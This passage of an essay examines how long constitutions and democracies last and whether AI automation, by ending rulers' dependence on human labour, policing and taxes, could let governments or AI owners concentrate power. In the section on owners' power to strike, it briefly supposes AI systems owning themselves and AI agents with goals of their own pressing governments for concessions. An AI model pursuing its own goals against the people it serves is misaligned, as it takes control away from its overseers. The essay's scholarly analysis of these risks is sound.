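| Each recent new constitution in a neighbouring country | 1.1 |
| A court with power to review laws against the constitution | 0.57 |

Moves towards democracy had no clear effect on the risk. Wars and coups are dangerous, but more than half of all constitutions survived even major shocks.

Ease of amendment made the largest difference among the features drafters can choose. Constitutions one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of lasting fifty years, while those one standard deviation harder had a 13 percent chance. These chances are equivalent to constant yearly risks of ending of about 0.7 and 4 percent. Elkins and colleagues measured ease by estimating how often each type of procedure led to amendments, after allowing for other political conditions. They may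 have missed some of those conditions, because countries whose parties trust each other might both write easier amendment rules and keep their constitutions longer. Some constitutions also last without being amended, as Japan's has since it came into force in 1947.

In democracies, constitutions ratified by the public or an elected convention lasted longer than others. This was not true in dictatorships, where a referendum may not reflect real consent. Elkins and colleagues found no clear evidence for their expectation that constitutions written under foreign occupation would be short-lived. They also found that longer texts were slightly more durable, though they had expected the opposite because detailed texts give rulers more to break. Brazil's 1988 constitution, drafted at a convention that invited proposals from citizens, ran to 41,404 words. At 38 years old, it has lasted about three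 times as long as the average Latin American constitution.

### Why the end of a constitution may not be the end of freedom

Chile still uses the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship introduced in 1980. Amendments in 1989 and 2005 removed many of its authoritarian features, and voters rejected proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023. Chileans therefore gained their freedom without a new constitution. Colombia kept its 1886 constitution for more than a century, even though a general seized power in 1953 and the two main parties later agreed to alternate the presidency regardless of how people voted.

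The Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions by 2006, more than any other country. Elkins and colleagues describe its government as authoritarian throughout. That overlooks the 1978 election, when voters removed President Joaquín Balaguer, but for most of the country's history a new constitution did not bring a new kind of government. Worldwide, only about half of transitions to democracy and a third of transitions to dictatorship came within three years of a new constitution. The survival of freedom therefore has to be measured separately from the survival of constitutions.

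### How long democracies last

In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) examined 101 democracies and 123 dictatorships in 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990, excluding countries that depended mainly on oil. They found that a democracy's chance of survival rose steadily with average income. If a democracy's yearly risk of collapse stays constant, its expected lifespan in years is one divided by that risk.

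| Income per person, in 1985 dollars | Democracies that fell each year | Expected lifespan at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 12.5 percent | 8 years |
| 1,001–2,000 | 5.7 percent | 18 years |
| 2,001–3,000 | 3.8 percent | 26 years |
| 3,001–4,000 | 3.3 percent | 30 years |
| 4,001–5,000 | 1.9 percent | 54 years |
| 5,001–6,000 | 0.9 percent | 113 years |
| 6,001–7,000 | 0.8 percent | 121 years |
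| Over 7,000 | None in 619 years of experience | No estimate |

The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, where income per person was $6,055 in 1975. Above that level, 32 democracies lasted a combined 736 years without a collapse, including 252 years in which their economies shrank. Economic downturns were much more dangerous for poorer democracies. Among all democracies, the yearly risk of collapse was 5.2 percent after a year of falling incomes and 1.6 percent after a year of growth.

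Przeworski and Limongi suggest that people in rich countries have less to gain from a dictatorship. An extra dollar matters less to people who already have a lot, so seizing a country's whole income is less tempting, and a rich country takes longer to rebuild what a fight destroys. Some economists doubt that income itself affects democracy. When they compared each country only with its own past, the link between the two disappeared, which suggests that older differences between countries may have made some both rich and democratic.

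Przeworski and Limongi also concluded that democracies above $6,055 "could expect to last forever", but 736 years without a failure are too few to show that. If the true risk of failure were 0.4 percent a year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in that time, and a democracy would have only a 67 percent chance of lasting a century. To have an even chance of lasting a millennium, a democracy would need an annual risk of no more than 0.07 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is that low would take about 4,300 years of democracy without a failure.

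Democracies richer than Argentina was in 1975 have since failed, at least by some measures. Argentina's income per person that year was roughly $13,000 in 2011 prices. In the same prices, Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, lists Malaysia in 2014 at $22,000, Turkey in 2018 at $19,000 and Hungary in 2018 at $26,000. Some of these judgments depend on how unfair an election can be before a country stops being a democracy.

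### Does age protect a democracy?

In *Which Democracies Will Last?*, Svolik (2014) looked for an age at which a democracy's risk of breakdown falls sharply and stays low. He found one for military coups but not for takeovers by elected leaders. Treisman reports that in Svolik's work the drop comes after about twenty years.

Coups used to account for a larger share of democratic breakdowns. In a series that begins in the early nineteenth century, Treisman found that 44 percent of breakdowns were coups and 49 percent were carried out by incumbents. In another series, which begins in 1972, coups made up 23 percent and incumbents were responsible for 76 percent. He attributes the change mainly to a steep fall in the number of coups. If Svolik is right, long experience of democracy protects countries best against coups, the threat that has become rarer. Treisman's results give some reason to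 hope that a democracy's age helps against both threats, but many of them are too imprecise to settle the question.

Treisman also estimated the risk that American democracy would break down, based on income, growth, democratic experience, past breakdowns and the politics of neighbouring countries. He used data up to about 2020 and several measures of democracy, each with its own threshold for breakdown. The last two columns below assume that each estimated risk stays constant.

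| Measure of democracy | Yearly risk in the United States | Chance of lasting a century | Chance of lasting a millennium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | 0.04 percent | 96 percent | 67 percent |
| V-Dem | 0.07 percent | 93 percent | 50 percent |
| Freedom House, "free" status | 0.6 percent | 55 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Lexical Index | 0.00002 percent | Over 99.9 percent | Over 99.9 percent |

By all four measures, the chance of surviving the next decade is 94 percent or higher. Over a millennium, the estimates range from near-certain failure to near-certain survival. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers seriously. His method is better at comparing countries, and by the Polity measure Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to lose its democracy than the United States was in 2018. Even that ratio depends on the model. It was 78 in an earlier version that Good Authority published,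 and it fell to 62 when he dropped the variables that had no clear effect.

The models have done fairly well on data not used to fit them. Using only income and state capacity, with data up to 1999, Treisman's Polity model predicted 22 breakdowns between 2000 and 2018, exactly the number that occurred. The V-Dem version predicted 19, but 40 occurred by V-Dem's measure. In the published study, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, Treisman (2023) still rated the American risk extremely low and judged the worldwide decline to be about what one would expect when so many new democracies were poor and inexperienced.

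Other scholars are more worried about the United States. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* identifies four threats to democracy: polarisation, conflict over who belongs in the community, high and rising inequality, and leaders who expand their own powers. Treisman tested inequality and found no link with breakdown, but he left out polarisation because he could not find a reliable measure covering enough countries and years. His low estimate is therefore weak evidence against the view that polarisation is the main danger. More recently, in ECPS's *Trump’s Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, Treisman himself saw many parallels between President Trump's tactics and those of rulers who keep power largely by controlling what people hear.

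V-Dem's 2026 downgrade of the United States to an electoral democracy falls outside the historical pattern, though it does not count as a breakdown in the table. In Treisman's data, the richest country to lose liberal democracy status was Poland in 2016, with an income of $25,000. American income was already $55,000 in 2018.

### Three republics that lasted for centuries

Modern democracies are too young to show whether free governments can last for many centuries, so writers on the subject often turn to older republics such as Venice. Its head of state, the doge, served for life, and several early doges tried to pass the office to their sons. The city's merchants gradually reduced the doge to something close to a chairman. Each new doge swore to obey a long list of limits on his power, and a committee could add to the list whenever a doge died. He could not open letters from foreign powers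 without others present. From 1268, nine rounds of drawing lots and voting selected the 41 men who elected him, which made the result very hard to rig. In 1355 the Council of Ten, whose members served for a single year, had Doge Marino Falier beheaded for plotting to make himself a prince.

These checks protected a small group. After 1297 membership of the Great Council became hereditary, and by the sixteenth century about 2,500 noblemen governed a city of roughly 150,000 people and many subject towns. The economists Diego Puga and Daniel Trefler argued in 2014 that long-distance trade had enriched the merchants who first restrained the doge, and that the wealthiest families then closed the council and kept rivals out of the most profitable trade. The system did much to prevent tyranny within Venice and survived until May 1797, when Napoleon's army threatened the city and the Great Council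 voted to dissolve itself.

The Roman Republic, which lasted from about 509 to 27 BC, fell to its own generals. Two consuls shared the highest office for one year and could block each other. Ten tribunes could veto the acts of other officials on behalf of ordinary citizens. Women and slaves could not vote, and for a long time the richest citizens had a majority of the voting groups in the assembly that elected the consuls. The checks on officials depended heavily on custom. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus had the assembly remove a colleague who was vetoing his land reform. When Gracchus sought a second term, a mob of senators and their followers killed him. Later generals led poor soldiers who relied on them for land. Sulla marched his army on Rome in 88 BC, and Julius Caesar began a civil war in 49 BC.

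Rome kept its republican institutions after it lost its freedom. Augustus, who had won the civil wars by 30 BC, kept the consuls, the Senate and the assemblies. He took the powers of a tribune without holding the office and retained command of most of the army. Romans could still elect officials for a time, but nobody could remove Augustus.

The Swiss cantons survived by changing how they were governed. The earliest were allied by 1291. Some governed themselves through open-air assemblies, while a few families came to dominate cities such as Bern. The cantons also jointly ruled territories whose people had no say in the alliance. French troops overthrew this order in 1798. The cantons later recovered much of their independence, fought a civil war in 1847 that killed about a hundred people, and adopted a federal constitution the next year. They rewrote it in 1874 and 1999. Men extended the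 federal vote to women only in 1971, so dating Swiss freedom from 1291 greatly overstates how long most Swiss women have had it.

### What past lifespans can say about the future

Venice and Rome are famous partly because they lasted, so using them as examples exaggerates how durable republics are. Most of the free cities of northern Italy lasted for much less time, and Guiso and colleagues found an average of about 195 years. With that average, if every city had faced the same constant risk of falling, about 8 in 100 would have lasted five centuries by luck alone. Venice's age is therefore weak evidence that its constitution was better than the others, and its lagoon also protected it from attack. A fair test would compare the checks in cities that fell early with those in cities that did not.

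The modern datasets avoid this problem by counting failures as well as survivors, but they cover little more than two centuries. States have existed for roughly five thousand years, and free government has been rare for most of that time. Failure rates have also changed within the period the datasets cover. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions adopted after 1945 faced about 1.7 times the yearly risk of failure of those adopted before 1919, even after allowing for other differences. Military coups against democracies, however, have become much less common. A forecast for the next century would depend on which of these trends continued.

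New technology can also make old rules unsuitable. Eleven of the 78 articles in Germany's 1871 constitution dealt with railways and the telegraph. Elkins and colleagues suggest that a rigid constitution may work well while technology changes slowly but fail when it changes fast.

An average taken from quiet years can miss rare disasters. Suppose a government is perfectly safe in ordinary times but faces one crisis each century that has a 30 percent chance of destroying it. It has a 70 percent chance of lasting a century but only a 2.8 percent chance of lasting a millennium. Someone who observed it for ninety quiet years would see no risk. Treisman's statement that no democracy has failed after more than 52 years excludes foreign occupations. That is reasonable for a study of internal weakness, but it leaves out endings like Venice's.

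People who lose their freedom can regain it. Przeworski and Limongi calculate the long-run share of democracies as a/(a + b), where a is the yearly chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy and b is the chance that a democracy becomes a dictatorship. In countries with incomes above $5,000, a was 5.7 percent and b was 0.23 percent, which gives a share of 96 percent. In countries below $1,000, the share was 5 percent. If only 0.1 percent of dictatorships in the richer group became democracies each year, and b stayed the same, the long-run share would drop to 30 percent. The 5.7 percent comes from just eight transitions, all in dictatorships that still relied on large numbers of soldiers, officials and workers.

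## Does free government depend on rulers needing human work?

Dictators have needed other people's work as much as elected governments have. No ruler can personally collect a country's taxes, guard its prisons and run its power stations. Several writers on AI think this dependence made free government possible, and that full automation would end it. They reason that soldiers, officials, taxpayers and workers can all refuse to cooperate. An army can stay in its barracks, and dockers can stop unloading ships. In their view, rulers granted rights partly to win people's cooperation and respect them partly for fear of losing it. If machines could do all the work, a refusal would no longer hurt the ruler, and he would have much less reason to respect anyone's rights.

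Rulers' dependence on human work is easy to document. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, notes that more than 70 percent of the British government's income comes from taxes on its population. It also cites Bangladesh, where in 2024 soldiers would not fire on protesters and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country. A single refusal is rarely enough to stop a government. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and found other commanders, whose soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

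Being needed has often failed to make people free, however. Slaveholders needed their slaves, and Stalin needed miners and soldiers. The Black Death of the fourteenth century made labour scarce across much of Europe. English farm workers won higher wages and most eventually escaped serfdom, but in the following centuries lords in much of eastern Europe bound their peasants more tightly to the land. Scarcity helps workers only if they can organise, leave or fight. Rulers' need for people is not enough to produce freedom, but freedom might be impossible to keep without that need.

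### A promise that the rich could not take back

In the nineteenth century, the small groups that governed most Western countries gave votes to people who were likely to tax them. Britain widened its electorate in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explained such reforms as a way to prevent revolution. The rich could have offered the poor money instead, but the poor had reason to expect the payments to stop once the danger passed. Votes are harder to take back, so granting them made the promise of future payments believable.

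Suppose a poor worker earns 10 a year, and the highest workable tax on the rich would give him another 10. A revolution would destroy part of the country's wealth but leave him with 14 a year. If he values each year at 0.9 times the year before, democracy is worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200 to him and revolution is worth 140. The rich could also keep power and pay him the extra 10 only in years when a revolt is possible. In such a year, this offer is worth 200 − 90(1 − q) to him, where q is the chance that a revolt is possible in any future year.

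If revolt is possible in only one year out of ten, the offer is worth 119. That is too little to stop the poor from revolting, so the rich have to give them the vote. If revolt is possible every other year, the offer is worth 155, and the poor accept it because they know they will soon be able to threaten the rich again. In this example, the rich can keep power by making welfare payments whenever revolt is possible in more than one year out of three. When it is possible less often, they have to extend the vote.

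Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the time, created an early welfare state. Germany is an awkward example because all men over 25 could vote for its national parliament from 1871. But that parliament could not dismiss the chancellor, and Prussia, the largest German state, gave the rich more weight in its own elections.

If revolt were never possible, the rich in this model would give the poor neither money nor the vote. The model does not directly show that an existing democracy would then collapse, because it assumes that nobody can withdraw the vote once the poor have it. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this assumption by pointing out that it is difficult to exclude people who have already formed political parties. Much of that difficulty comes from what the excluded could do in return, such as striking, rioting or refusing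 to pay taxes. If automation made those responses harmless, taking back the vote would become much easier.

### A valley between factories and full automation

In the essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel applied this theory to the distant future and argued that democracy will probably recede within the next several centuries, if people are still around. He estimated about a four in five chance that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now.

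Garfinkel's case rests partly on history. Nearly all states were dictatorships until the last two hundred years. Some small states, such as those of ancient Greece, came close to democracy for a few centuries but lost it as they grew or fell to larger powers. Many other trends have lasted about two centuries and then reversed. European witch-hunting, for example, spread quickly from the early sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Garfinkel also gives examples of trends that have lasted. Christianity and Islam have been widespread for well over a thousand years, and the rise of states shows no sign of reversing.

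A rough calculation gives a similar forecast. Suppose all we know about a trend is that it has lasted 200 years and we are equally likely to be observing it at any point in its life. The chance that it will last at least another 1,000 years is then 200/1,200, or about 17 percent. But we know more than that about democracy. Stasavage showed that many early societies governed themselves through councils, so the long record of dictatorship applies mainly to large states. Garfinkel also did not count two-century-old trends systematically, so we can't tell from his examples what share of them reverse.

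The rest of his case explains why democracy spread when it did. In farming societies the rich lived off land, which poor voters could easily divide among themselves. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrial employers also benefited from some things voters wanted, such as schools, because they needed educated workers. The rich also had more to fear from refusing workers the vote, because workers lived close together in cities, mass armies armed them, and a strike in one industry could stop production in many others.

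Full automation would reverse most of these changes. Employers would gain nothing from educating workers they did not need, strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing, and machines might break up protests. Most people would live on welfare and a small group on investments, and it would be hard to argue that the rich had earned their position by working. Garfinkel therefore expected demands for drastic redistribution to grow just as the rich lost their reasons to compromise. He compared the present to a valley between industrialisation and automation, where conditions for democracy are unusually good.

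He did not expect people to leave the valley soon. He cited a survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to match people at every task within about 150 years, though he was unsure whether the forecast was reasonable. AI progress since 2021 makes that forecast look slow.

Automation could instead leave the owners with little to gain from a fight over redistribution. If it made an economy a hundred times richer, they could give everyone else today's average income for 1 percent of output. Przeworski and Limongi similarly suggest that people in rich countries have less to gain from a dictatorship. But people who receive an income only because the owners choose to pay it would be like Pettit's slave with a kind master.

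### Losing influence without a coup

Garfinkel wrote about elites who might stop making concessions, while Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence even if nobody set out to take it. Citizens control governments and companies openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these institutions cannot work without them. A company that replaces its staff with AI saves money, and a government that refuses to automate may fall behind its rivals. Each decision to automate can be sensible by itself, but together these decisions make people less necessary to the economy, culture and the state.

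Kulveit and colleagues expect governments funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have little reason to represent their citizens. Redistribution would keep people fed, but it would also make them dependent on a state that no longer relied on them. As AI systems made more economic decisions, markets might also respond less to what people want.

Ball (2026) makes a similar argument about the state in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the opening post of a blog by OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, though he writes for himself, not the company. He describes the modern state as the result of long bargaining between property owners, political leaders and the people. Rulers had to bargain because they needed soldiers, police and officials, and workers to fund them. If autonomous weapons could supply the force, data centres the revenue and software the administration, rulers might no longer need to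 bargain with the whole of society. Ball warns that people could lose control in this way even while they continued to vote.

Critics dispute who would gain the power that most people lost. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, and if they do earn wages, people could tax away more than half of them. On this view, power is likely to concentrate among a few people rather than pass to machines. That difference would matter greatly for humanity's future, but a citizen whose vote no longer counts is equally powerless in both cases.

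These scenarios also depend on how far automation goes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped early, rulers would still need some human work. But even partial automation can weaken the public, because it reduces the number of people a ruler has to keep loyal. With 10 million to spend on bonuses, he could give 100 each to 100,000 police officers or 10,000 each to 1,000 people who operate police robots. The larger bonuses would make the operators' loyalty much easier to buy, as selectorate theory predicts for any small winning coalition. A thousand people are also easier to screen and watch than a hundred thousand.

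### Soldiers, workers and the vote

If governments extended the vote because they feared revolt, electorates should have grown when revolt seemed more likely. Riots at home are a poor test of this, because the same political crisis could cause both the riots and the reform. So Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, looked at revolutions abroad, which would alarm a government without being caused by its own politics. They studied twelve western European countries from 1820 to 1938, controlling for income, education, urban growth and war.

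One more revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of just under two percentage points in the share of the potential electorate that could vote. If the higher threat continued, the increase would eventually reach about 33 points, because each year's electorate built on the last. Countries closer to the upheaval reacted more strongly, which makes a coincidence less likely. British leaders also said openly that they feared revolution. Lord Grey, who introduced the reform bill of 1831, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

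Military service offers another test. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) examined 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote, including 47 in which governments extended it to more social classes. Without conscription, the chance of an extension was about 1.5 percent a year, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3 percent in peacetime and 11.9 percent in wartime. Over a four-year war, those rates would mean about a 40 percent chance of an extension with conscription and 6 percent without it.

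Ingesson and colleagues think governments gave men the vote to compensate them for risking their lives. If governments had mainly feared armed revolt, they would have expected many kinds of reform once the soldiers came home. But they found no link between conscription and either transitions to democracy after wars or votes for women alone. Aidt and Jensen favour a different explanation, but in both accounts people won the vote because the government needed their service or their restraint.

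The same study gives much less support to the idea that democracies *survive* because they need soldiers. Conscription made no difference to whether a democracy broke down or suffered a coup. Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century, yet its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

Countries have also kept the vote after their need for large armies declined. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) traced the size of the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, and precise long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took away anyone's vote as a result. Their governments still needed volunteers, taxpayers and workers, so these cases show only that democracy can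 survive the loss of one kind of dependence on citizens.

The kind of work employers needed also seems to have mattered. Boix (2023) points out in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* that early factories employed masses of unskilled people at low wages. Labour's share of British national income fell from about 60 percent in 1800 to 45 percent by 1845, and the rich considered universal suffrage far too dangerous. Twentieth-century assembly lines needed people who could read instructions and repair machines. These workers' wages rose, incomes became more equal, and the rich had less to fear from their votes.

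Democracy can also disappear quickly while rulers still need people. After the First World War, by Boix's count, 28 countries, or 42 percent of all independent states, had competitive elections in which all men could vote. By 1940 only 13 did. Germany, Italy and other new dictatorships needed enormous numbers of workers and soldiers, and got them through propaganda, material benefits and terror. Rulers needed human labour as much in 1940 as in 1920, so this collapse had other causes.

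### What oil money did to governments

Some governments already live on income that requires little work from their citizens. Political scientists call these countries rentier states, and the usual examples are the oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf. They are the closest existing parallel to a government that could live on the output of data centres.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, asked whether oil explains why rising incomes have not made the rich states of the Middle East democratic. A ruler with oil can keep taxes low, spend heavily on supporters and pay for large security forces. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that the usual comparisons between countries could not rule out other causes, such as a country's history or its neighbours' politics. They compared each country with its own past, using data from as far back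 as 1800, and found no sign that oil or minerals had held democracy back.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the relationship between oil and democratization depended on the period. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries covered by the data provided little evidence about oil's effect. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil became democratic more than twice as often. When only countries with at least $500 of oil per person were counted as oil producers, other dictatorships were five times as likely to become democratic.

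Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to help dictators stay in power when their governments began to receive the money directly. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies owned most of the oil industry in poorer countries and kept most of the profit. In the 1970s, governments took over the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. The timing fits this explanation, but much else changed around 1980, and governments that seized oil companies may have differed from others in ways that also kept them authoritarian. The comparison is also about dictatorships that failed to become democracies. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, likewise concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, which is different from saying that it destroys democracies.

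Norway shows that a democracy can become rich from oil and stay free. It had let all adults vote for more than half a century when companies found a large oilfield off its coast in 1969. The state now owns an investment fund worth about two trillion dollars, which pays for roughly a quarter of the government's budget.

Before oil, Kuwait's ruling family relied on taxes from merchants, who set up an elected council in 1938 to limit the ruler's power. The political scientist Jill Crystal describes how the merchants later gave up most of their political role in return for a share of the oil wealth. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for much of the time since 1963, but in May 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years.

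The order of events probably explains much of this contrast. Norway had parties, courts and a free press before the oil money arrived, just as Europe's assemblies were established before strong bureaucracies. Established democracies would have the same advantage when facing advanced AI. However, Venezuela had been a democracy for 18 years when it nationalised its oil in 1976, and it later lost its freedom. Norway's government still needs people to pay most of its taxes and run its hospitals, so it has never faced the situation Garfinkel feared.

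Even the Gulf monarchies spend money on their citizens to prevent unrest. When revolts spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits. A ruler who needs no taxes may still fear crowds, and he will stop fearing them only if he can control them cheaply.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

China offers some evidence on whether AI can do this. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of government contracts for facial-recognition systems with data on local unrest. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that buying it reduced later unrest.

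Police might buy cameras just when protests are about to fade anyway, so the economists also used the weather, which affects protests but is outside officials' control. Weather that favored protest raised unrest less in places whose police had already bought more facial recognition. This is good evidence that the cameras had some effect, though it cannot show that they would stop a nationwide uprising.

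The same four economists later found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. These countries showed no similar preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese products.

Surveillance may also reduce what governments offer the public. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they gained digital surveillance systems. Local governments with the new systems arrested more activists and spent more on security, but provided fewer public goods. A government that cannot identify its opponents has to keep the whole population reasonably content, but surveillance lets it arrest a few people and spend less on everyone else. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts this change when revolt becomes less of a danger.

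None of this has made protest impossible. In November 2022, crowds in several of China's most closely watched cities demonstrated against strict Covid controls. The government dropped most of the controls within weeks, although the economic damage and the spread of the virus also contributed. Facial recognition helps police find people, but human officers make the arrests, so Chinese leaders still depend on their obedience.

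### Could the owners of AI go on strike?

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), reject the comparison with oil states. They point out that the economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work Kulveit and colleagues drew on, defined a rentier state more narrowly, as one whose income comes from abroad, with only a few of its people involved in earning it. A Gulf government owns its oil and sells it to foreigners, so it can ignore most of its citizens. A government that taxed AI companies at home would need its citizens to keep those companies running and to pay the tax. If the owners refused, or threatened to shut down production, the government would lose revenue just as it does when workers strike.

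They also expect voters to act long before they become powerless. Earlier waves of automation hurt particular trades, whose members could be outvoted. If AI took most people's jobs, a majority would want higher taxes on AI's owners and more generous benefits. People receiving those benefits would still be the economy's main customers, so companies would keep making what those customers wanted. Some recipients would buy shares in AI companies, which would spread ownership and make the state depend on more people.

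Goldstein and Salib doubt that human work will lose its value as easily as others assume. Suppose an AI system can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs or $50 an hour planning gardens. As long as there are drugs left to design, its owner will not use it on gardens, so a person can still earn up to $50 an hour planning them. Some customers may also prefer to deal with people. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that wages could fall if AI ran out of more valuable work, or if it competed with people for scarce resources people need to live. A wage also does not guarantee political power, since a strike by garden planners would worry a government much less than one by soldiers or electricians.

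The reply is strongest against the claim that replacing taxes on labour with taxes on capital would free governments from depending on their citizens, because a state can depend on people for their property as well as their work. Who benefits from this dependence varies with who owns the AI. Goldstein and Salib describe four possibilities.

| Who owns the AI | Who could withhold revenue from the government |
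|---|---|
| The government | Almost nobody, as in a Gulf oil state |
| A few competing companies | Those companies' owners |
| Many people and firms, using cheap models | A broad range of citizens |
| The AI systems themselves | The AI systems |

Only broad ownership would give most citizens something like the power of a general strike. If three companies paid 90 percent of all taxes, the government would have to listen to their owners, but someone who lived on benefits would have nothing to withhold. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an extreme but unlikely case in which AI companies could punish whole countries by cutting off services those countries relied on. The companies would have the power to strike, and they might use it to resist the taxes that supported everyone else.

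Income earned at home could have the same effect as oil. Income from abroad frees a ruler from depending on his people because most of them play no part in producing it. Most would also play no part in producing the income from a domestic data centre that a few hundred people could run.

Goldstein and Salib answer that concentrated ownership might even help the majority. If one company owned all the AI, voters could elect a government to seize it or tax it heavily, and its owners would be too few to outvote them. They note that democracies have long taxed their highest earners at high rates. But if the state seized the company, it would own the source of its income, as Gulf governments do. The oil nationalisations of the 1970s were popular in many countries, and Andersen and Ross's evidence suggests that they helped dictatorships last longer. A heavy tax would be safer, because the owners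 could still resist an abusive government.

Voters can tax or seize a company only if the government continues to obey election results. Selectorate theory explains how a leader treats people whose votes he needs, but it assumes that he needs them. In Fearon's model, he needs them because ignoring an election risks a mass revolt. If he no longer had to fear a revolt, he could keep holding elections without obeying the results, and the majority's wish to tax the rich would not protect the majority. Carvalho expects elites who no longer fear revolt to lose their reasons to support public education or a guaranteed income.

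Automated policing would also weaken the owners' power to strike. A government cannot easily force a surgeon to operate well, because the skill is in her head. But if it had obedient machines to enforce its orders, it could seize a data centre and perhaps keep it running with little help from the owner. Private ownership therefore protects freedom best while police and judges are willing to refuse unlawful orders.

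Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why rulers might still have to fear revolt. New technology could give ordinary people powerful weapons, and AI agents with goals of their own might also demand concessions. The weapons would be a poor substitute for strikes and peaceful protests, which usually need wide support. A few fanatics could use them without public support, and that danger would give governments a strong argument for closer surveillance. Bargaining by AI agents would protect the public only if the agents wanted the same things as the public, such as the higher taxes and benefits that Goldstein and Salib think poor AI agents might seek.

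## How could AI concentrate power despite existing checks?

A ruler who had nothing to fear from a revolt might still face courts, a legislature and rival politicians. AI could help him get past them lawfully by letting him use his existing powers on a much larger scale. It could also help a small group seize power illegally, or strengthen companies, criminals and other private groups until the government could no longer restrain them.

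### Old powers on a larger scale

In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that shortages of staff, time and information have restrained presidents more than the law has. AI could end those shortages, he argued, and let presidents gain power within existing law. He expected this to happen through more frequent emergencies, near-complete enforcement of the law, control of information, secrecy around military AI and direct control of the civil service.

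Rozenshtein thought the AI systems of 2025 or the next few years would be enough for all this. He set aside artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at nearly all mental work) as speculative and "possibly decades away". AI has since advanced faster than that phrase suggests. In the same lecture, he expected AI to build large software projects by 2030 at the latest, and by November 2026 it was already writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. He also expected AI to carry out research projects lasting several weeks, but OpenAI's automated research intern can still only handle projects lasting a few days. His argument does not depend on general AI, but faster progress leaves legislators less time to respond.

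The Constitution and federal statutes give American presidents extra powers in an emergency, and courts have usually deferred to presidents who use them. In 1863 the Supreme Court upheld Abraham Lincoln's blockade of southern ports, and in 1944 it upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Rozenshtein argues that these powers were tolerable because emergencies were rare and temporary. AI could make emergencies frequent by helping hostile states attack power grids, banks and water systems. He imagines an attack that ends within 48 hours, after which the government keeps the surveillance it set up in response and expands it in the next crisis.

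The United States already had more than forty declared emergencies in force when he spoke, so their formal end was never much of a limit. The courts have also been less compliant than he expected. One of his examples of emergency power was Trump's tariffs, which the Supreme Court rejected four months later. But importers had already been paying them for about a year, and courts that slow can do little during a two-day crisis.

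Governments also enforce their laws only partly, because they have too few investigators and prosecutors to pursue every breach. The US Constitution tells the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and the Supreme Court has accepted that agencies must choose cases because their resources are limited. If software could detect every overstayed visa and draft every deportation order, a president could argue that he was free to enforce the law completely, or even that he had to.

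Complete enforcement would make many laws harsher than legislators intended. Suppose legislators want each illegal dumping of waste to cost a company 1,000 on average, and they expect inspectors to catch one case in twenty, so they set the fine at 20,000. If sensors and software catch every case, the average penalty rises to 20,000 without a vote to increase it. Complete enforcement would also remove the protection that Sunstein saw for citizens in a separate decision to prosecute.

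If AI let a president detect every breach of the law, he could have his opponents punished and ignore his friends' offenses. American courts forbid prosecutors to choose defendants for their race or political speech. But since 1996, defendants who want to see the prosecutors' files on this have first had to show that similar people were not prosecuted, and few can do that. Selective enforcement seems a more likely danger than perfectly even enforcement, because even enforcement would also fall on the president's supporters.

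### Can a government talk its way past the checks?

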